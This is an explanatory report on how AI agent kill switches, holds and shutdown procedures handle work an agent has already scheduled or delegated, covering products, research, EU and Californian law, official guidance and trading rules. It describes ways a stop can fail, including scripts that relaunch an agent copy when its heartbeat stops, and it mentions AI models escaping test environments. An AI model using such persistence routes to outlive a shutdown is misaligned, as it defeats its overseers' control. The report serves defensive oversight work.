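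Its other control, agent containment, is closer to the one shown on stage. ServiceNow's *AI Control Tower release notes* (2025), which the company has since updated, list the agents it can deactivate: ServiceNow's own, those on two Amazon services and, with limited support, those on Google's Vertex AI. The control can also revoke an agent's session tokens through Okta. ServiceNow's *AI Control Tower release notes* (2026) add agents on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry to the list. ServiceNow says a newer policy system can block a single session, an agent, a model or everything at once. This system sends its policies to each enforcement point, which then makes decisions without contacting the central system. Decisions are fast as a result, but an enforcement point that has lost its connection may not receive the stop.

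| Control | What it cuts off | What sets it off | Effect on a cron script that calls no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuleSoft Agent Kill Switch | The agent's access to protected model proxies | A person, after a review | None described |
| ServiceNow kill switch for triggers | A trigger that fires too often | A daily check, after three days | None |
| ServiceNow agent containment | The agent on supported platforms, and its Okta session tokens | An operator or a policy | The script fails only if it uses a revoked token |
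| Okta kill switch | The agent's ability to get new tokens | An administrator | The script fails once its token expires, if it uses one from Okta |

MuleSoft advises customers to practice killing and restoring a test agent before they have to do it for real. In a more demanding test, the agent would first schedule a job for ten minutes later and queue a few messages. The operator would then kill the agent, wait, and check whether the job ran and the messages arrived. The operator would check again after restoring the agent, because returning its permissions might let the waiting work run.

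## Which pending work should be cancelled, held or allowed to finish?

If the shop's owner stops the agent for issuing wrong refunds, every other job it set up is suspect too. Cancelling them all is the quickest response, but some may protect the shop, and a payment stopped halfway can leave a customer worse off than one that finished or never started.

### The case for cancelling everything

An owner who no longer trusts an agent has little reason to trust a script it wrote an hour earlier. Cancelling everything also takes less time than judging each job.

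A narrower stop can miss work that the fault has already reached. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) put a fault into the output of one agent in a group that shares data, then raised an alert and checked whether any action based on the faulty data still took effect. The methods they compared included cancel commands built on the A2A protocol and two settings of their own system, Airlock.

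| Response to the alert | Runs with no faulty action afterwards | Healthy work kept without repeating it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel only the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| Cancel every agent | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Airlock: pause everything the faulty data reached | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock: choose the least disruptive set of controls | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling only the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output. Clearing the queue of outgoing actions would not have helped much. When the alert came, the agents had issued only one of the 76 harmful actions that a stop could still have prevented. The other 75 would have come from tasks that had not run yet.

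Airlock does better because it records which agent read which data and can trace a fault forward. However, the researchers tested their own system, told it where the fault began, and routed every protected action through gateways they controlled. When they overloaded the record-keeping, it fell as much as 91 seconds behind, and only 1 of 22 runs stayed free of faulty actions. The shop's owner has no such record and relies on outside services, so they may realistically have to choose between cancelling too little and cancelling too much.

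### What cancelling everything breaks

Imagine that the agent had also set up three other jobs:

- A backup copies the shop's database every night at 03:00.
- A script will renew the website's certificate on Wednesday. The certificate proves to browsers that they have reached the real site, and the current one expires on Friday.
- A two-step payment charges a customer $80, then pays $60 to a supplier, who ships the goods. The charge has gone through when the owner presses stop.

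Missing one backup does no harm unless the database fails before the next one. Cancelling the certificate renewal has no visible effect until Friday, when browsers start warning customers away from the site. Cancelling the payment does harm immediately, because the customer has paid for goods that nobody will ship.

Davidovič's *Distributed Periodic Scheduling with Cron* describes the same variety among the jobs that Google's internal scheduler runs. A clean-up job that runs every five minutes can skip a run, but a monthly payroll job must not, and a newsletter must not go out twice. The scheduler can't distinguish between these jobs, so it generally skips a run rather than risk a double one, because a skipped run is easier to fix. Somebody has to notice the skipped run to fix it, so a stop should produce a list of the work it prevented.

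Killing a job also wastes the work it has done. Google's *Data Processing Pipelines* warns that a large job that saves no intermediate progress has to start over if it is killed. If the owner kills a three-hour backup ten minutes before the end, the next attempt takes another three hours.

### Three treatments

*Cancelling* a job removes it, so it can't run unless somebody creates it again. *Holding* a job keeps it but prevents it from running until somebody decides what to do with it. Letting a job *finish* means allowing it to run despite the stop.

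Holding is usually the best first response because the owner can still cancel the job or let it finish later. Where a service has no pause command, the owner can copy the job's details, cancel it and recreate it if it proves sound. For the 17:00 announcement, the owner would save the text and the list of recipients. Airlock combines reversible holds with permanent withdrawals of permission. It can hold more than necessary at first, then release the extra holds once every machine involved has confirmed the controls that remain.

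A job that is allowed to finish needs permission from someone other than the stopped agent. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, the new permission must cover the same remaining operation and allow no wider effects, and tasks the job has created don't inherit it. For example, the owner could approve a certificate renewal under their own account. Restoring the agent's key just for that job would also revive the agent's other jobs.

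### The facts that decide

The choice depends on how much time is left, the harm if the job runs, the harm if it doesn't, and whether anyone can check its content.

A hold has to take effect before the job does. Airlock relies on a control only if it meets this condition:

time now + planning allowance + time for the order to arrive < time of the effect

By default, the system allows 0.05 seconds for planning and 0.4 seconds for the order to arrive. When control messages were delayed by four seconds, a version that ignored these deadlines let a faulty action through in 1 of 12 runs. A human operator also needs time to read and decide. For example, if the email service guarantees cancellations only until 16:50 and the owner needs 20 minutes to check the announcement, the check has to start by 16:30.

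The two harms can be compared with a rough calculation. Let p be the chance that the job is faulty, R the cost if a faulty job runs, and D the cost if a sound job doesn't. Running the job is better when:

p × R < (1 − p) × D

Suppose the price update has a 10% chance of being faulty. Wrong prices overnight would cost the shop $5,000, and keeping yesterday's prices when the update is correct would cost $100. The expected cost is 0.1 × $5,000 = $500 for running the update and 0.9 × $100 = $90 for skipping it, so the owner should hold it. If reading the script reduces the chance of a fault to 1%, the expected cost becomes $50 for running it and $99 for skipping it, and the owner should let it run. Owners will rarely know these figures exactly, but the example shows why a job that somebody can check should be held rather than cancelled immediately.

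The owner can read a script or a stored message in advance, but can't check what the agent will do when a new order wakes it.

| Item | Time left at 14:00 on Monday | Harm if it runs and is faulty | Harm if it doesn't run | Can the owner check it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund request | None | Money goes to the wrong customer | A customer waits | Only in the provider's records | Too late to choose |
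| 400 customer messages | About 3 seconds until the next one | Customers receive false information | Customers miss news | Yes | Hold, then release or cancel |
| Announcement email | 2 hours 50 minutes | Same, for everyone on the list | The news is late | Yes | Save a copy and cancel |
| Price update | 12 hours | Wrong prices overnight | Old prices stay | Yes | Hold until somebody reads the script |
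| New-order webhook | Until the next order | The agent acts again | Orders go unhandled | No | Hold the orders for a person |
| Invoice reminder | 3 days | A customer gets a wrong demand | Payment comes late | Yes | Finish if the invoice is right, otherwise cancel |
| Backup | 13 hours | It overwrites a good copy or sends data to the wrong place | No fresh copy | Yes | Finish once somebody has read the script |
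| Certificate renewal | Until Wednesday | The website stops working | Browser warnings from Friday | Yes | Finish under the owner's account |
| Two-step payment | Until the next step | The supplier is paid for a mistaken order | A customer has paid for nothing | Yes, against the order | Hold, then finish or refund |

Stopping only some of an agent's actions can let harm continue if the harm is defined too narrowly. In one of the tests by Zhan and colleagues, a smart-home assistant read a corrupted schedule. Airlock's least disruptive setting withdrew the assistant's permission to control a lamp but let it keep answering users, because the researchers had left replies unprotected. No wrong lamp command got through. But when the alert came late, the assistant gave about 33 more answers per run based on the corrupted schedule, and none was correct. Fully pausing the assistant prevented those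 answers.

### Stopping between two steps

The two-step payment is an example of a *saga*, an idea from database research. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long database operation into a sequence of smaller transactions so that it wouldn't delay short operations. The database guarantees that either all the transactions complete or *compensating transactions* make up for any that finished. For the $80 charge, the compensating transaction is a refund.

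Some steps have no compensating action that can adequately undo them. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls the point of no return the *pivot*. The system can undo its work until it passes the pivot, after which it has to complete the remaining steps.

If the supplier never gives refunds, paying the supplier is the pivot. An owner who stops the agent before that payment can still refund the customer or approve the payment. Once the supplier has the money, any remaining step, such as sending the delivery address, should go ahead, because otherwise the customer and the shop will both have paid for goods that stay in the warehouse.

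The best place to check for a stop is therefore just before the pivot. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* recommends putting irreversible steps after all the critical checks, and pausing for human review when a decision is ambiguous or has a large impact. Workflow engines' stop commands take effect wherever the workflow is, whether before or after the pivot, so its developer has to mark the pivot beforehand.

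*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying every action in advance as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and requiring explicit permission for non-compensable ones. It reports that current production systems fall furthest short of its design in rollback. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any rollback mechanism.

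The stopped agent's model is a poor choice for working out how to undo the agent's actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that a language model can hallucinate when it has to find the right compensating action and fill in its details. tianpan.co recommends that the developer who connects a tool write its undo action at the same time.

### When a compensating step fails

The refund can fail too, for example if the customer has closed the card. Microsoft advises recording progress so that the undo can resume from the failed step, and making each step safe to repeat. If retries keep failing, the system should alert a person and explain why.

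Stopping an agent can itself block a compensating action, such as a refund. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a control layer for agents, treats any compensation as a new operation that needs its own authorisation. The refund fails if it relies on an agent key that the owner has revoked, and it is delayed if it is in a queue that the owner has put on hold. Compensating actions therefore need a separate account and queue that the stop leaves running and the agent can't use.

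The supplier payment has to stay on hold until the refund is resolved. If both went through, the shop would return the customer's $80 and also pay $60 for goods the customer would get for free.

### The order of a stop

The parts of a system can refill or restart each other, so a stop should begin with whatever creates new work:

1. Block new handovers, so that the agent can't add jobs while the owner is clearing them.
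2. Disable schedules and webhooks, which would otherwise fill the queues and start new sessions.
3. Hold the queues, so that workers receive no more tasks.
4. Stop the workers, letting any that are between two steps reach a safe point if there is time.

If an owner kills the workers first, they might restart and work on the same tasks while the agent adds more. Once the queue is on hold, any tasks that a killed worker returns stay in it. The owner searches for leftover work after these steps, just as Zhu and Wang scan only once their barriers are in place.

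This order leaves the queue running during the first two steps, which is a problem when the queue is the most urgent concern. If those steps take three minutes, the workers send another 60 messages. If one command can pause the queue, the owner should run it immediately and check the queue again after disabling the schedules.

### Jobs that start when the agent's signal stops

Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. This kind of job has to be dealt with before any of these steps. Such programs also have legitimate uses, such as starting a spare system when the main one crashes.

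In the shop, the harness might send a signal every minute to a script that starts a second copy of the agent if it receives no signal for five minutes. If the harness sent its last signal at 13:59:30 and the owner stopped it at 14:00, the copy would start at 14:04:30. Blocking the agent's outgoing actions could also cause the copy to start, because the signal is one of those actions.

The owner therefore has to disable the script while the signal is still arriving, but in an emergency there may be no time to look for such a script. Blocking new agent sessions at the moment of the stop would keep the copy from working, but it would not prevent a script from doing something else, such as deleting files.

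### Missed runs after a restart

When the owner ends a hold, the scheduler has to handle the runs missed during it. For example, a nightly 02:00 price update held from Monday at 14:00 until Friday at 11:00 misses four runs, one each day from Tuesday to Friday.

The Kubernetes documentation warns that if a suspended CronJob has no starting deadline, "the missed Jobs are scheduled immediately" when somebody resumes it. Engineers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, could not tell whether this meant every missed run or only the latest. Wikimedia's *Investigate startingDeadlineSeconds setting for kubernetes CronJobs* reports that when they tried it in 2025, only one job started. In the shop's case, that job would change prices at 11:00 on Friday, while customers were shopping.

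A starting deadline prevents this by limiting how late a run may begin. With an eight-hour deadline, Friday's run could start no later than 10:00, so the next run would be at 02:00 on Saturday.

Ordinary cron doesn't run missed jobs later because it keeps no record of which jobs it has started. Anacron, a related program for computers that are often switched off, stores the time of each job's last launch and runs missed jobs later, but it only handles jobs that run daily or less often, according to Davidovič.

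| Scheduler | Why the job did not run | Runs missed | Runs made up after 11:00 on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes, no deadline | Suspended | 4 | 1, in Wikimedia's experience |
| Kubernetes, 8-hour deadline | Suspended | 4 | 0 |
| Cron | Server off | 4 | 0 |
| Anacron | Server off | 4 | 1 |

Kubernetes also doesn't start a missed job if its CronJob has no deadline and has missed more than 100 runs. It logs an error instead. An hourly job would pass that limit after a little over four days. In an example from Kubernetes, a job is due every minute from 08:30, but the controller is down until 10:21. The job has missed more than 100 runs, so it does not start. With a 200-second deadline, the controller counts only the three runs missed in the last 200 seconds, and the job starts at 10:22.

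The Wikimedia engineers inferred that a job suspended past the limit would start again only if somebody deleted and recreated it. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the limit applies to catching up on missed runs and doesn't mean the CronJob will stop running. An operator who has suspended a frequent job for several days should check that it runs again after being resumed, particularly if it is a backup.

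### Releasing held queues

A held queue keeps everything that arrived during the stop. If the shop receives 12 orders an hour and holds them from Monday at 14:00 until Tuesday at 09:00, 228 orders will be waiting. A harness that starts a session for every order at once could repeat the same mistake 228 times before anybody notices. Releasing five orders and checking the results before releasing the rest limits the damage to those five.

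If the harness handles 60 orders an hour while 12 new ones arrive, the backlog shrinks by 48 an hour. Clearing the 228 waiting orders would then take 228 ÷ 48 = 4.75 hours, until about 13:45.

Some held work becomes incorrect before the owner releases it. For example, a message written on Monday that promises delivery "today" is false if it is sent on Tuesday. Somebody therefore has to check held work again, even if it was correct when the agent wrote it.

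Restarting in roughly the reverse order of the stop keeps the load under control. The owner can start a few workers, release the queues slowly, and then turn the schedules back on before letting the agent hand over new work. The owner should turn on any script that waits for the agent's signal last, once the signal is arriving again, or the script will treat the restart as another failure.

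## What do laws and standards require a stop to reach?

The main legal provisions on stopping AI describe halting a system or a model. None of those covered here expressly extends to a job that the system has handed to a scheduler or an email service. EU financial regulation goes further by requiring firms that trade by algorithm, since 2018, to be able to cancel orders they have already sent to an exchange.

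### The stop provision in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets its most detailed requirements for *high-risk* AI systems. These include systems that rank job applicants, assess people's credit or help run critical infrastructure, as well as AI built into some regulated products. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee such a system, which includes being able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

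The duty falls mainly on the *provider*, which develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The provider must build the oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or identify measures for the *deployer* (the organisation that uses the system) to put in place. Deployers must also assign oversight to competent people, and suspend use of the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

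The shop's agent would probably fall outside Article 14, because refunds, prices and customer messages aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 14 could apply if the agent also assessed whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. An owner who built the agent could then be both its provider and its deployer.

No provider has to comply yet. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026). The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain Article 14 and the deployers' duties (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

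The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to write technical standards. Once the EU publishes a standard in its Official Journal, regulators will presume that a provider following it complies with the duties it covers. A standard could therefore settle in practice what a stop has to reach.

### Two readings of "safe state"

The Act doesn't define "safe state". If Article 14 applied to the shop's agent, a narrow reading would require the provider to ensure only that the agent's loop ends cleanly, without damaging files or losing records. On a broad reading, the halt wouldn't be safe while an unchecked price update that the agent scheduled was still due to run at 02:00.

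The grammar supports the narrow reading, because "the system" is what comes to a halt. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A fixed script in a cron table infers nothing, so it looks more like an output of the agent than part of it. Article 14 also covers outputs separately, in the item just before the one on the stop button. INNOQ's *Article 14* reproduces the wording that requires effective oversight "during the period in which the AI system is in use". A stopped agent is arguably no longer in use, although the owner is arguably still using it while its jobs keep changing prices.

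Supporters of the broad reading can point to the word "safe", which would add little if any clean halt were enough. They can also point to Article 14's stated aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A queue of wrong decisions about people's credit threatens those rights even after the agent has stopped.

In IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, a safe state is a state of the equipment under control. A factory press, for example, is in a safe state when it has stopped moving, whatever its controller is doing. The EU's Machinery Directive explicitly requires that, where machines are designed to work together, their stop controls can also stop related equipment if it would be dangerous for that equipment to continue.

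The Machinery Directive can also support the narrow reading of the stop button. It shows that EU lawmakers knew how to extend a stop to connected equipment, and they included no such words in the AI Act. On the wording alone, the narrow reading is stronger.

But a provider that relied on it might still have to deal with pending work, because of the separate item on outputs. That item, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires that people overseeing the system be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output". A price change the agent has scheduled for 02:00 is an output that the owner can still override at 14:00, if the owner can find and cancel it. The provider might therefore have to supply a list of pending jobs and a way to cancel them. The drafters may have had simpler cases in mind, such as a recruiter overruling a ranking of job applicants, and it is unclear from the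 item whether the owner must be able to override 400 outputs at once.

Under either reading, the Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so it is unlikely to make a provider do the impossible, such as recall a refund that a payment company has already recorded. Reaching a safe state may also mean letting some work finish, such as a two-step payment that is already half complete.

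Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written a guideline on Article 14. The EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the article, but it is unlikely to receive a case about the stop button before the duty applies.

### "Full shutdown" in California

California's legislature tried to define a shutdown in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill covering developers of the most expensive AI models. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to the summary in Legiplex's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

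The final bill defined a full shutdown as ending the training of a covered model and the operation of any covered model or derivative that the developer controlled. The definition didn't include tasks the model had already started or scheduled. If the shop's agent had used a covered model and the developer had switched that model off at 14:00, the shutdown would have met the bill's definition, but the price update would still have run because the script doesn't call a model.

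A separate duty for companies that rent out large computing clusters came closer. They would have needed to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train or operate a covered model. Such a shutdown could also have ended other jobs on the same machines, but it would not have affected an announcement held by an outside email service. The bill would also have required developers to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

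Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that it would curtail innovation, as CalMatters reported. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to assess catastrophic risks, and requires the state to set up a system for reporting serious incidents. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a summary in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists no duty to be able to shut a model down.

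Californian interest in shutdowns revived in 2026, after AI models escaped from test environments. In September, Newsom signed an order that asked experts to consider a mandatory shutoff but did not require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). In October, Klaassen and Frazier complained in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers wanted kill switches without making clear who would use them, when, and what they would shut off.

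The state's recommendations followed on 18 November, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would have to develop verified "risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These proposals are not yet binding. The announcement, like SB 1047, describes shutting down models. A containment protocol could also cover jobs scheduled by a model's agents, but only if lawmakers wrote that in or the verifiers insisted on it.

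The same announcement mentions two bills Newsom had recently signed, one creating a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and the other a register of AI auditors. Neither is a shutdown law, but they could matter later because an outside assessor could check for leftover work after a test shutdown, a step that a developer testing its own stop might skip.

### Official guidance on stopping agents

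The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* in October 2026. This voluntary guidance covers incidents during the training and testing of highly capable agents, which it calls "super intelligence" agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, described it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments.

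It advises organisations to build ways to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity". "Activity" is broader than "agent" or "model", and could include a script that the agent started. It also advises them to identify, map and restrict potential *persistence mechanisms* on internal and external systems, which comes closer to naming scheduled work. A persistence mechanism is anything that lets a program or an intruder stay on a system after a restart or a lost login. ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, lists scheduled tasks and cron jobs as persistence mechanisms.

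Before an agent first runs, an organisation following this practice would look for the places where the agent could leave a job. This is better than looking after a stop, when jobs may already be due. Later practices cover shutting down undesired activity and verifying containment before agents resume.

However, the guidance has a gap for ordinary business use. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant *uninstructed* actions, which neither its operator nor an attacker directed. A nightly price update that the shop's owner had asked the agent to set up would not fit that definition, even if it ran after a stop and set every price incorrectly. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the guidance mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and say only that the practices may also apply to those that deploy them.

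The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), published on 12 November, has a similar focus and covers tests of agents' cybersecurity abilities. It advises operators to test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure they can isolate systems as well as stop the testing. It also recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly, and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

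Isolation and revocation could disable jobs that nobody had found, but they could not recall a message an outside service had already accepted. The guidance does not cover production environments, where agents do real work, so the shop's owner would have to consult the agency's separate publication on adopting agents.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 as voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents, such as the shop. The framework recommends mechanisms for taking a malfunctioning agent offline and limiting how far its effects can spread, for example by running it in a contained environment with restricted network access. Such limits could help with pending work, because an agent that can't reach an email service can't schedule an email there. Taking the agent offline would not, by itself,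 remove the shop's cron line or its queued messages.

Lu proposes a coordinated shutdown that expressly covers delegated and scheduled work. This proposal is more specific than the US or Australian guidance, but no authority requires anyone to follow it.

### The trading rule

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides when to buy and sell, then sends orders to *trading venues*, such as stock exchanges. An order may wait at the venue until somebody accepts its price. If the firm switches off the program in the meantime, the order can still go through, just as the shop's announcement can still go out at 17:00.

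Article 12 of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to have *kill functionality*, the ability to cancel immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues it is connected to. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order it has sent.

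Article 14 of the same regulation separately requires the firm to be able to shut down its algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions. The firm's emergency plans must also include another way to manage outstanding orders and positions. A firm that could switch off its program but couldn't cancel the program's orders would comply with one article and break the other. In the AI Act, a single phrase about a safe state has to cover both stopping the program and cancelling its orders.

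Venues also have a duty under a companion regulation, (EU) 2017/584. They must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks and is technically unable to cancel them itself, for example because its systems have crashed.

The rule covers only unexecuted orders. Once a trade has gone through, the firm has to make another trade to get out of it, at the market price at that time.

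### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital lost control of its trading system. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in an October 2013 order.

Knight's system took customers' orders, called *parent orders*, and split each one into smaller *child orders*, which it sent to the market until the parent order was complete. In the days before the failure, Knight installed new code on the system's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still had a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so when orders with that setting reached that server, it ran Power Peg.

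Power Peg originally stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the code that tracked this and did not retest Power Peg. The eighth server therefore kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

In about 45 minutes, the fault turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million, and the SEC fined it a further $12 million.

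Knight's staff tried to fix the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Power Peg was still on those servers, so new parent orders now triggered it there too, and the losses grew. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automated emails mentioning Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

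Cancelling waiting orders would probably have saved Knight little, because so many of its orders were turning into trades almost at once. Knight first needed a way to block new orders. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control at the last point before orders left for the market, such as a check comparing the orders leaving the system with those entering it. Such a check would have caught the excess child orders even though nobody yet knew which server was producing them.

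If an agent issues refunds quickly and the payment provider records each one within a second, a power to cancel pending refunds covers only those issued in the last second. The owner has to rely on blocking the next refund.

### Could agents meet a similar rule?

Firms can follow the trading rule partly because they know where their orders are. Each firm connects to a limited number of venues, under an agreement with each, and every order has an identifier. Many venues use FIX, a common message format for electronic trading, which includes commands for cancelling one order or many. The venue either confirms the cancellation or rejects the request, for example because it came too late.

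| | Trading orders | The shop agent's pending work |
|---|---|---|
| Where it waits | Venues the firm is connected to | Six systems of different kinds, and any others the agent can reach |
| What links it to its source | The firm must be able to trace each order to an algorithm | An inventory or owner tags, if somebody has set them up |
| How to cancel it | Similar commands at each venue, with a reply | A different method in each system, and none for a refund that the provider has recorded |
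| Who has a legal duty | The firm and the venue | At most the agent's provider and deployer |
| When it is too late | When the trade executes, which the venue reports | Depends on the service, and may be unknown |

The shop's biggest gap is in legal duties. A trading venue must cancel a member's orders on request, but the AI Act's stop provision would not require the email service to cancel the announcement if the owner's computer failed and the owner asked it to.

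Cancelling is also safer for trading orders than for agents' jobs. A firm that cancels a waiting order usually just misses a trade, but a shop that cancels its certificate renewal loses customers when the certificate expires. Article 12 lets the firm decide which orders to cancel. A rule for agents would need to allow the same choice, plus the option of holding a job instead of cancelling it.

The shop could still meet a rule of this kind for much of its work. The queue, the email service, the workflow engine and cron all provide some way to remove work that hasn't started, and the owner controls three of the four. A regulator could require a deployer to know which agent created each job and to be able to cancel or hold it. It could also require the deployer to put a gate or a delay in front of the agent's requests to services that can't cancel. A commercial kill switch that only cuts an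 agent off from its model would not satisfy these requirements.

Complying would limit the agent's freedom to use new tools. A trading firm can't send an order to a venue it has never connected to, but an agent that can run any command may sign up for an online scheduling service its deployer has never heard of. The deployer would therefore have to give the agent a fixed list of services and block the rest, which would suit a refund agent better than a research or programming agent that needs the open internet.
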